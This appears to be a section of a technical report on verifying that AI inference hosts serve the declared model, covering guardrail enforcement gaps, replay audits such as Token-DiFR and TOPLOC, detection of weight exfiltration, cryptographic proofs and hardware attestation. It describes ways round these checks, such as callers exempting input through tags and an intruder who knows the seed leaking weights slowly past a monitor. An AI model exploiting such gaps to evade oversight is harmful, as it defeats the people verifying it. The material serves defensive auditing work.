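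Cloud providers offer settings that make skipped checks less likely. Bedrock has an access rule that requires a named guardrail, but it works only where administrators have added it. Datadog checks for policies that lack this rule, including broad policies that allow every Bedrock action and so permit unguarded model calls without listing them explicitly.

A stronger setting applies a guardrail automatically to model calls across an account or a whole organisation, even if the caller doesn't specify one. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) tells administrators to choose a numbered version of the guardrail, because a numbered version's configuration cannot change. Callers can still add other guardrails, and the strictest rule applies. By default, Bedrock blocks deletion of a guardrail while this setting uses it. To test the setting, AWS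 recommends making an ordinary model call from an affected account and checking the response for the guardrail's assessment.

This setting still leaves some gaps. Account administrators have to enable it separately in each region. They also have to set Bedrock to ignore callers' tags; otherwise, a caller can still exempt part of an input. AWS gives the same advice for organisation-wide policies, but the sample policy directly below it sets the tag option to "honor" instead of "ignore", so callers can still exempt input if an administrator copies the sample. Administrators can also exclude particular models, and an incorrect guardrail address can leave the safeguards unenforced, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*.

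Operators should also watch for changes to the guardrails. AWS's *Permissions for using cross-Region inference with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists separate permissions for creating, updating, deleting and reading a guardrail, so an operator can give the first three to a few people, log each use, and set an alert for every update or deletion. A scheduled program with only the reading permission can compare the current thresholds with the reference record and raise an alarm if any is weaker. This would catch the change from 0.5 to 0.8 that the two test inputs missed.

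Google's filtering service, Model Armor, lets an organisation set minimum thresholds, called floor settings. Developers configure their filters through templates, and Model Armor rejects any new or edited template that is less strict than the floor, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*. Templates that predate the floor may still be weaker. Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings* explains that customers on the higher tiers of Security Command Center get an alert about those.

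An administrator with the right permission can override or disable the organisation's floor for a single project. The same settings page offers "Inspect only", which detects violations in requests to Gemini models without blocking them. An operator who relies on the floor needs alerts for changes to these settings as well as to the templates.

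## Recomputing answers with a trusted copy

An auditor who has the declared weights can run a request again and compare the result with the host's answer. The auditor can choose real requests after the host has answered them, so the host has no test prompts to recognise. The comparison is difficult because two runs of the same request often produce different text, even when the host uses the declared weights.

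### Why honest runs differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Between 256 and 512, bf16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

The order of additions depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into blocks. But a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same bits every time, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows. The lab concluded that changing load is the main reason services give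 varying answers (quoted in Willison, 2025).

*MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the batch size changed 0.32% to 1.27% of tokens, depending on the model and the task. At a rate of 0.5% per token, a 300-token answer would have about a 78% chance of at least one change. A single change is enough to make the rest of the answer differ, because the model then continues from different words. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

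Different chips, software versions and ways of splitting a model across chips also change the order of additions. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, may be especially sensitive, because a tiny difference can send a token to a different sub-network.

### Making the software deterministic

Engineers can write code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the serving programs vLLM and SGLang have both adopted this approach. It proposes instead that the server generate text at normal speed, check it, and redo any token that fails. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the calculation always has the same shape. In its test, each of three models gave identical tokens and log-probabilities for 32 prompts whether each prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32, though the answers were at most eight tokens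 long.

These features are not yet routine. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* calls its version a beta and warns that it may reduce performance. Its list of tested models includes DeepSeek's releases up to V3.1, but not V4.1 Flash, which the shop's host runs.

If an auditor and a host run the same deterministic software on identical chips, the auditor can check an answer by comparing two hashes. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system built on this idea. Two machines with H100 chips processed 1,000 prompts, and the hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. Between A100 and H100 chips, the logits differed by about 0.0000001, which is enough to change a hash, so the system needs a separate pool of verifiers for each type of chip. An auditor whose chips or software differ from the host's needs a test that tolerates small differences.

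### Scoring each token with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to check answers by recomputing them with a trusted copy of the model. It works because the random seed determines nearly every token once the model and settings are fixed.

vLLM picks tokens by adding a random amount, called Gumbel noise, to each candidate's logit and taking the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

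where ℓ_i is the logit, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. This gives each token the same probability as the method described earlier, which compares a single random number with the probabilities. The seed fixes all the noise values, so an auditor who knows the seed can regenerate them. In the refund example, at temperature 1 and with invented noise values, the totals might be:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
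|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 3 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| pending | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| late | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With this seed, the correct token is "pending". The score for the host's token is the highest total minus that token's total, which gives 0 for "pending", 0.3 for "approved" and 2.6 for "late". Rounding seldom closes a gap as wide as 2.6. But if the noise for "approved" had been −0.101, its total would have been 2.899, and a tiny rounding difference could have made an honest host choose it. The score would then be only 0.001, so harmless mismatches like this add little.

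The auditor uses the trusted copy to process the prompt and the host's finished answer in one forward pass, rather than to generate a new answer. This single run through the network gives the logits at every position. Each position's logits depend on the tokens the host actually returned, so one mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Processing finished text is also three to five times faster than generating it.

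The auditor caps extreme scores, averages the scores of many tokens, and flags the host if the average exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold by scoring answers from set-ups known to be honest.

### How many tokens the test needs

In the experiments, over 98% of an honest host's tokens exactly matched the auditor's. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtler changes, such as an 8-bit cache, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because more than 95% of tokens often still match after a small change and matching tokens provide no evidence of it.

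A detector with an AUC above 0.999 can still have a practical weakness, because AUC covers all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag many honest hosts. Karvonen and colleagues also calculated AUC using only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, this restricted AUC for 4-bit quantisation was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

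Those figures come from the baseline that accepts both A100 and H200 chips. That baseline could not detect the change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 even over 10,000 tokens, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the chips and software matched.

Another set-up ran the same Qwen model at full precision in different software (from Hugging Face) and deviated about as much as an 8-bit cache did. The researchers left it out of their main baseline because it would have made an 8-bit cache look acceptable.

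Token-DiFR needs the host to accept a seed and disclose how its software picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test it with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them.

At temperature zero, the model doesn't choose tokens at random, so an auditor can test a host without sharing a seed. In November 2025, the researchers checked five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens for each. Groq's score was between those of the full-precision model and a copy with an 8-bit cache, which fits its advertised near-16-bit service. SiliconFlow's score was close to that of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their deviation. The test covers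 only requests at temperature zero, and a dishonest host could treat those differently from others.

### Fingerprints of the calculation

A host can also return evidence from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its logits. Activations reveal changes that leave the chosen token the same, but a full record is too large to send with every answer. Several methods therefore compress the activations into a short fingerprint, which the auditor compares with one computed from a trusted copy.

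*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the 128 largest activations in the final layer, because rounding affects large values least. It stores their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens instead of about 262,000. Most of the researchers worked at Prime Intellect, the hosting company that later had the break-in.

The auditor recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. A run fails if more than 38 differ. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 differences, while runs with a different model had at least 125. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, so the method is also useful for detecting secretly added prompts.

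Ong and colleagues report that *TOPLOC* detects changes of model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues write that its fixed threshold misses minor deviations such as quantisation. Both findings can be true because the precision test in *TOPLOC* compared 32-bit with 16-bit calculations, a much larger difference than most customers need to detect. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit results is small, and that telling them apart may require identical hardware. The weakness also lies more in the threshold than in the fingerprints. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier for each model on the same fingerprints, it detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from relatively few tokens.

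Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that the host and auditor share. This reduces thousands of numbers to as few as one or two while roughly preserving the distance between different sets of activations. For the same accuracy, it needed 25% to 75% less data than *TOPLOC*. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it complemented Token-DiFR:

| Deviation | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
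|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 with 300 tokens | 0.985 with 2 tokens |
| 8-bit cache | 0.930 with 3,000 tokens | 0.929 with 8 tokens |
| Wrong seed | 0.998 with 100 tokens | 0.506 with 16 tokens |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 with 10,000 tokens | 0.507 with 16 tokens |

The figures are AUCs at false-alarm rates below 1%. Activation-DiFR detects precision changes from far fewer tokens, but it does not examine how the host picked each token, so it cannot reliably detect a wrong seed or temperature.

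A third method, SVIP, avoids rerunning the large model. A trusted party trains a small model to recognise the relationship between an input and the activations it should produce. Ong and colleagues, who developed a competing method, report that checking took 5.6 milliseconds with SVIP, against 81 for *TOPLOC*, but that SVIP flagged 3% of honest results and missed 4.41% of dishonest ones. SVIP's security also depends on the trusted party retraining the small model regularly.

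Nobody has published a test of these fingerprints on a change like the one at Prime Intellect, where the intruder modified the existing model's weights. Ong and colleagues expect slight changes from fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a different model.

### Consistency and authorship

A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model produces those activations when it processes the text, but not that the model wrote the text. For example, someone at the host could type "Your refund is denied" and run the declared model over that sentence. The fingerprint would match because the activations are genuine, even though the model might have approved the refund.

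Researchers disagree about how much money a host could save this way. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the host would save little because it must still run the declared model. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a host could generate text with a cheaper model and use the declared one only to process the result. Processing finished text is several times faster than generating it, so the saving could be substantial, although the host would need both models in memory.

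A shared seed closes most of this gap. In the refund example, the seed prescribed "pending", so any other word at that position would count against the host. The customer or a trusted party should choose the seed before the host answers, so the host cannot look for one that suits its text. When two tokens are nearly tied, an auditor has to accept either, which still leaves the host a little freedom. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Token-DiFR with fingerprints where the stakes are highest.

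### How many answers to check

An auditor does not have to replay everything. If the auditor selects each answer at random with probability a, the chance of selecting at least one of n altered answers is

P = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If one audited answer is conclusive, auditing 0.5% of traffic has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one of 1,000 altered answers. For 100 altered answers, the chance is 39%. Sticky routing does not affect these probabilities, because the auditor selects from all answers after the host has sent them. The selection has to stay secret until then.

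One answer is often not conclusive. If an audit recognises an altered answer with probability d, then a in the formula becomes a × d. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, work through a case in which a host alters 10% of its answers and an audit recognises only 1% of the altered answers it examines, but never flags an honest one. Detecting the host with 95% probability then takes

log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 audited answers

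That is very little for a service that handles millions of requests a day, but more than a small customer may want to replay.

False alarms make a rarely used substitute harder to detect. Suppose the shop has 100,000 saved answers, of which 1,000 came from a substitute, and audits 500. About five of the 500 will be from the substitute. If the test wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, it will also produce about five false alarms. Averaging the scores of all 500 would not help much, because the 495 genuine answers would outweigh the other five. Spot checks are therefore most reliable when the substitute is clearly different or handles most of the traffic.

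### Replay against stolen weights

Researchers have also developed replay to catch an intruder who steals a model's weights through its answers. An intruder who controls a server could encode the weights by choosing among plausible tokens, while an accomplice collects the text as an ordinary customer.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose logging every prompt, answer and seed, then replaying a secret random sample on an isolated verification server. Any token that differs from what the seed should produce is suspicious, so a careful intruder can hide data only where rounding could have caused the difference. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about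 one. They give the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions.

Rinberg and colleagues classify individual tokens and let each company decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. This policy flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 responses. Honest replays differed on only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens, but between 41% and 87% of responses had at least one difference.

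Their alternative accumulates evidence over many responses. It looks for mismatches with a wide gap between the two highest totals, which rounding seldom causes. Suppose 10% of honest responses contain one. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1. At its strongest setting, it multiplies the value by 5.5 after a response with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after a response without one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

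0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the evidence does not grow on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor raises an alarm at 200. Allowing for error in the estimated 10%, the total probability of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee requires the prompts, hardware and software to stay as they were during calibration, so a routine software update means recalibrating.

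The monitor typically raised an alarm after 6 to 14 responses when the intruder did not know the seed. It raised no alarms in 1,000 honest streams for each model, although all of a model's streams reused the same 250 responses. An intruder who knew the seed could often avoid detection by leaking data more slowly. On the two mixture-of-experts models, the monitor caught such leaks in at most 1.7% of streams. Leaking data that slowly would greatly delay the theft of a whole model but could still expose small secrets.

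The same method could suit a customer who replays answers every day to check for model substitution, because repeating an ordinary test with a 1% false-alarm rate would eventually flag even an honest host.

### Who can replay a closed model

Replay requires the model's weights, so customers can use it only when the developer publishes them. Even then, it can be expensive. *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out that a *TOPLOC* verifier still needs substantial GPU memory. To check DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the shop would need hardware like its host's, such as four H200 chips, or an auditor with that hardware.

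For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer and those it trusts with the weights can run a replay. A developer can use replays to catch intruders and faults on its own servers or those of a cloud company that sells its model. The trusted copy should run on separately maintained software, because a copy with the same bug would reproduce the same wrong tokens. One of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 was in the software that finds the most probable tokens, and a replay using the same software might have missed it.

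If the developer reruns requests itself, customers get no independent evidence of wrongdoing by the developer. An outside auditor could provide that evidence if the developer granted access to the weights and to a random sample of real traffic. Guo and colleagues propose that the developer keep the weights private and instead publish a commitment to its model, then produce cryptographic proofs for a few randomly chosen requests.

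## Cryptographic proofs that a model was run correctly

An auditor who replays answers needs the model's weights and hardware that can run it. A cryptographic proof is extra data that the host sends with the answer, and the customer can check it on an ordinary computer without running the model or seeing its weights. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

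In its simplest form, the claim is

y = f(w, x)

for a committed set of weights w, an input x and an output y. A commitment is a short value, such as a hash, that fixes data without revealing it.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) defines three properties that a proof of correct execution should have. Completeness means that an honest host can always produce a proof that the customer accepts, so the false-alarm rate is zero. Soundness means that a dishonest host has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted, so the check has a power of almost 100% on every answer it covers. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights or the intermediate results beyond the truth of the claim.

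### A test that works by hand

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much easier than calculating it. Suppose a host has to multiply A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], where each inner bracket is a row. The true product is [[4, 4], [10, 8]], but the host reports C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]].

Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, finds the error without repeating the multiplication. The customer picks a random vector v of zeros and ones, then compares A(Bv) with Cv:

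| v | Bv | A(Bv) | Cv | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Error caught |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |

The second vector misses the error because its zero cancels the second column, which contains the wrong number. Two of the four possible vectors catch this error. For matrices of any size, a false product passes one test with probability at most 1/2, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million attempts. The customer can also draw each entry of v from two billion possible values, so that a single test misses an error at most once in two billion attempts.

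The test saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 5,120 by 5,120 matrices in the ordinary way takes 134 billion multiplications, while one test takes 79 million.

The host must commit to C before it learns v. If it knew that v would be (1, 0), it could put any errors it liked in the second column.

### Commitments

Freivalds' test requires the customer to have all three matrices. In a language model these include the weights, which may be secret, and intermediate results too large to send. The host therefore commits to the matrices and proves statements about the committed data.

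A common method is the Merkle tree. The host hashes the data in small blocks, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left, which serves as the commitment. To reveal one block out of a million, the host sends the block and 20 hashes, and the customer recomputes the final hash from them.

Checking a few random blocks would usually miss an error in a single number, so the host first encodes the data to spread errors out. It treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores the polynomial's values at twice as many points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than half of those points. Changing one number in the list therefore changes more than half of the stored values, and a few random checks will almost certainly find a difference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses this encoding and checks each column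 of weights in 153 random places.

The customer doesn't have to be online to send random challenges, because the host can derive them by hashing everything it has sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. If the host changes any earlier message, the challenges change too, so it can't adjust the data to suit them.

### Checking long sums

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and the sumcheck protocol lets a host prove a sum without the customer adding it up. Take the bottom-right entry of the true product above, 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8, and number its two terms k = 0 and k = 1. The line a(k) = 3 + k gives the first factors, 3 and 4. The line b(k) = 2k gives the second factors, 0 and 2. The host sends the product of the two lines,

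g(k) = (3 + k) × 2k = 6k + 2k²

and the customer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8. The customer then picks a random k, say 5, and checks that g(5), which is 80, equals a(5) × b(5) = 8 × 10.

A host that claims the sum is 9 has to send a different formula, such as 6k + 3k², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. At k = 5 this gives 105 instead of 80, so the check fails. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of k, so with two billion possible values, the false claim has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

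Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. The host can also combine all the entries of a matrix product using random multipliers, much as Freivalds' test does, so that one sumcheck covers the whole matrix.

At the end of the sumcheck, the customer needs only one value from each matrix, a(5) and b(5) in the example. The host proves that these match its commitments. The weights need no further proof, but the host also has to show that the previous layer produced this layer's input, which takes another sumcheck. The host repeats this layer by layer, working backwards from the model's answer until it reaches the prompt.

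Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. This can let a false result through, because different numbers can have the same remainder (9 and 2 both leave 2 when divided by 7). Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every intermediate number so that no result can wrap around.

### Lookup tables for the other steps

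Some steps in a model, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. For these steps, the designers publish a table of every allowed input and its output, and the host proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

Suppose the table contains the entries 2, 5 and 7, and the host looked up 5, 5 and 2. The host then claims that

1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) + 0/(Z − 7)

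where the left side lists the lookups and the right side counts how often each table entry occurs. The customer tests this at a random Z. If the host had used 6, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 6), and no choice of counts on the right could match it. To handle pairs, the host first merges each input and output into one number using a random multiplier.

This method has a loophole when the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p. If a false entry such as 6 appears p times, its terms add up to p/(Z − 6), which is zero, so the check misses it. A *Sable* proof for 4,096 tokens makes about 108 billion lookups, roughly 50 times its prime, so Solberg splits them into 103 groups and checks each group separately.

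*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses lookup tables with 65,536 entries, one for each possible 16-bit input. Using these tables changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.01% in three small language models. Simple polynomial approximations more than doubled perplexity. Each extra input bit doubles the number of entries, so longer inputs would need far larger tables. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that avoids this by splitting an input into pieces of about 5 to 12 bits and looking up each piece.

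### Proofs of components, layers and single passes

The zkLLM system, published in 2024, brought these methods to models with up to 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues report that, for LLaMA-2-13B, it took 986 seconds to create the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds that this pass covered 2,048 tokens on one A100 chip and that the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

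Karvonen and colleagues also cite an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but a host can instead prove a single forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer.

*NanoZK* proves each layer separately, so several machines can work on different layers at once. A chain of hashes links the proofs to ensure that the output of one layer is the input of the next. An auditor can check only some of the layers, but this gives no protection against tampering in the others. The host must therefore commit to all its intermediate results before it learns which layers the auditor will check.

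The largest complete layer in the *NanoZK* experiments had a width of 128, meaning it represented each token with 128 numbers, and its proof took 94.2 seconds on a CPU. The smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 768. *NanoZK* projects that the proof for a layer of that size would take about 68 seconds on a GPU.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, an attempt to do this for a much larger model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Wang converted the model to integer arithmetic, which increased its size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. The plan is to prove small pieces of the calculation and merge the proofs until one proof covers everything. Each proof is about 32 to 36 kilobytes and takes about a third of a second to check, however many pieces it covers.

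The published timings cover only individual components, not a complete layer, token or answer. On a desktop workstation, proving one matrix product for an input of 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds, or almost 57 hours. About 95% of that time went on proofs about the weights. Yunxiao Wang proposes reusing these proofs for later requests, but they depend on the random number used to test the product. A host that reused them would know the number in advance and could choose a false product that passes the test.

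### Proofs of full answers

*Sable* proves a full answer from a model of practical size. Its main test used Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, converted to integer arithmetic with 8-bit weights. The intermediate results for a long request do not fit in memory, so the software proves one layer at a time and recalculates what it needs. These are the results on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, a recent GPU:

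| Request | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check on one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| One sequence of 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

In these tests, the model generated only the last 16 tokens of each sequence, and the rest was the prompt. The time depends mostly on the total length, so a longer answer to a shorter prompt should take about as long. Per parameter and token, *Sable* was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although zkLLM ran on an older chip.

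Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. At public GPU prices, Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That could be acceptable for a disputed refund, but few shops would pay it for every message. Hardware attestation is much cheaper, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

*Sable* is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the whole model. The current version therefore suits only models whose weights are already public. An auditor also sees parts of the calculation for each request, so a host should not combine different customers' requests in one proof.

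Anthropic's FlashProve, introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), does hide the weights. Solberg, who compares it with *Sable*, reports that it proves runs of a third party's 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion for each token. On one H100 chip, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, so a batch takes almost four minutes. Each request gets a proof of about 18.8 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.

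By default, however, a FlashProve proof checks the choice of only one token, the one that follows the 1,024-token sequence. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's top choice. The speeds of FlashProve and *Sable* are therefore for different tasks.

According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. The company calls these alpha results, and its system is limited to 16,000 tokens and integer arithmetic, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. DeepProve also proves whole generated sequences and runs on ordinary server CPUs, but only for small models. It handled 86 tokens per minute for a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. Xia and colleagues warn against ranking such systems by their reported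 performance figures, because hardware, security level, number format and input length all differ.

A host can reduce the expense by proving only a random sample of its answers, as Guo and colleagues propose. If proving an answer costs 50 times as much as generating it, proving 0.5% of answers adds about 25% to the host's computing bill. The host would be unable to prove any sampled answer that came from a substitute model. Answers from the correct model always pass, so the shop would not have to rule out false alarms, as it does with replay. The host must keep the data needed to prove every answer, because it doesn't know in advance which ones the shop will choose.

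### Proving a property of the model

*zkLLMPoT* is designed to let an auditor measure how a model behaves in general, rather than check whether it produced one particular answer. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how strongly the model favours refusing a harmful request. The auditor reveals the test requests only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then runs the model on them and proves the score without revealing the weights.

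The order matters because a developer who knew the requests in advance could train the model to do well on them. The modified model at Prime Intellect refused almost no harmful requests, so it would probably have failed such an audit. Passing would show that the committed model behaves well, but customers would still need proof that this model answers their own requests.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so a complete proof could take longer.

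### Letting a referee settle disputes

Refereed computation avoids most of the overhead of proofs by having several parties run the same request. If their answers match, the customer accepts the result. If the answers differ, a referee finds the first step on which the parties disagree and recomputes only that step.

Suppose the shop sends a request to two hosts, and one approves the refund while the other denies it. Each host has saved a hash of its intermediate results after every layer for every token. A 300-token answer from a model with 64 layers has 19,200 such steps. The referee asks both hosts for their hash at the halfway step. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee repeats this on the half that contains the disagreement and finds the disputed step in at most 15 rounds.

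The hosts agree on the input to that step, so the referee needs only that input and one layer's weights, which it can check against the commitment to the model. It then computes the step and rejects the host whose result is wrong. For a large matrix product, it could use Freivalds' test instead of doing the whole multiplication.

Using two hosts takes about twice the normal computation, compared with 40 to 95 times for the proofs described above. But as Xia and colleagues point out, the shop has to assume that at least one host is honest. If both use the same cheap substitute, their answers will match and the referee will never get involved. This could happen without any conspiracy if both hosts secretly buy from the same supplier, so adding more hosts helps only if they are independent.

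The hosts' calculations also must be exactly reproducible, or rounding differences between honest hosts will cause disputes. This requires the deterministic software described earlier, usually on identical chips. Every host sees the customer's prompt and needs a copy of the weights, so the method is hard to use for private data or closed models.

### What the proof has to include

A proof applies only to the exact calculation it describes, which may differ from the service the customer thinks they bought. *Sable*, for example, proves that an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B was run correctly. On a standard set of text, the integer version and the usual 16-bit version had the same most probable next token at only 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity was 8.3% higher. For FlashProve, the most probable token differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

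The integer version can still be a good model. Two Qwen3 models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But the host has to use the integer version to produce the actual answers, because the proof doesn't cover answers from the 16-bit version. The shop should therefore test the integer version and name it in the reference record.

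*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving answers from ordinary 8-bit and 16-bit serving software. In calibration on five models, the checks did not reject any honest calculation. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet completed the argument that this version is zero-knowledge.

The way the host picks tokens also has to be part of the proof. If a proof covers only the probabilities, the host can choose any plausible token and claim that chance selected it. Solberg therefore writes the claim as

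y = F(W, x, r)

where r is a random seed. *Sable* calculates the seed from a random number supplied by the customer, the prompt, the settings and the commitment to the weights, so the host cannot choose it directly. A host could still refuse to answer until it gets a seed it likes, which customers can detect by counting refusals.

The proof must also cover where the answer ends. Suppose the model writes, "Your refund is approved once you return the kettle," and the host delivers only "Your refund is approved". Every token in the shortened answer is genuine, but *Sable* rejects it because the model had neither produced a stop token nor reached the length limit. According to Solberg, FlashProve would accept it as a shorter reply.

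The input x has to contain everything the model read. A host that adds a hidden instruction to the shop's prompt can't produce a valid proof for the original prompt. To check this, the shop has to convert the text into tokens itself and know any system prompt the host normally adds. The proof does not cover input and output filters, which need separate evidence.

Finally, the customer has to get the commitment from a source other than the host. The intruder at Prime Intellect could not have produced valid proofs for the original model using the modified weights. But if the company had calculated a new commitment from those weights and sent it to customers, every proof would have passed. For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files and the program that converts them to integers. They also have to check the lookup tables and other constants, because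 a host that supplied its own tables could change the calculation without changing the weights. For a closed model, customers depend on the developer to tell them which commitment belongs to which model name.

Anthropic and its collaborators used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. They tested the programs that carry out the protocol but did not formally verify them, so a programming error could still make the checker accept a false proof.

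## Attesting the machine and signing the answer

Hardware attestation is an alternative to cryptographic proofs that requires less computation. The host runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. The processor signs a statement identifying the software it loaded there, which a customer can check remotely. As Cai and colleagues point out, the customer then relies on the chipmaker's hardware instead of the host's honesty.

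### How remote attestation works

Suppose the shop's host runs its model server in a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual computer inside a TEE. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Before the shop sends a customer's message, a program on its side (the verifier) checks the server. The process has five steps:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. This hash is the measurement.
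2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The server gives the processor the nonce and a hash of the public key for its encrypted connection to the shop.
4. The processor puts the measurement, its firmware version and the server's data into a report, and signs the report with a key tied to that machine.
5. The verifier checks the report, and the shop sends the message only if every check passes.

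The last two rows of this checklist apply to AI services in particular:

| The verifier checks that | Failure this prevents |
|---|---|
| The signature's certificates lead back to the chipmaker | Someone signs a report with their own key and has no TEE at all |
| The chipmaker still accepts the firmware version | The host exploits a known flaw in old firmware |
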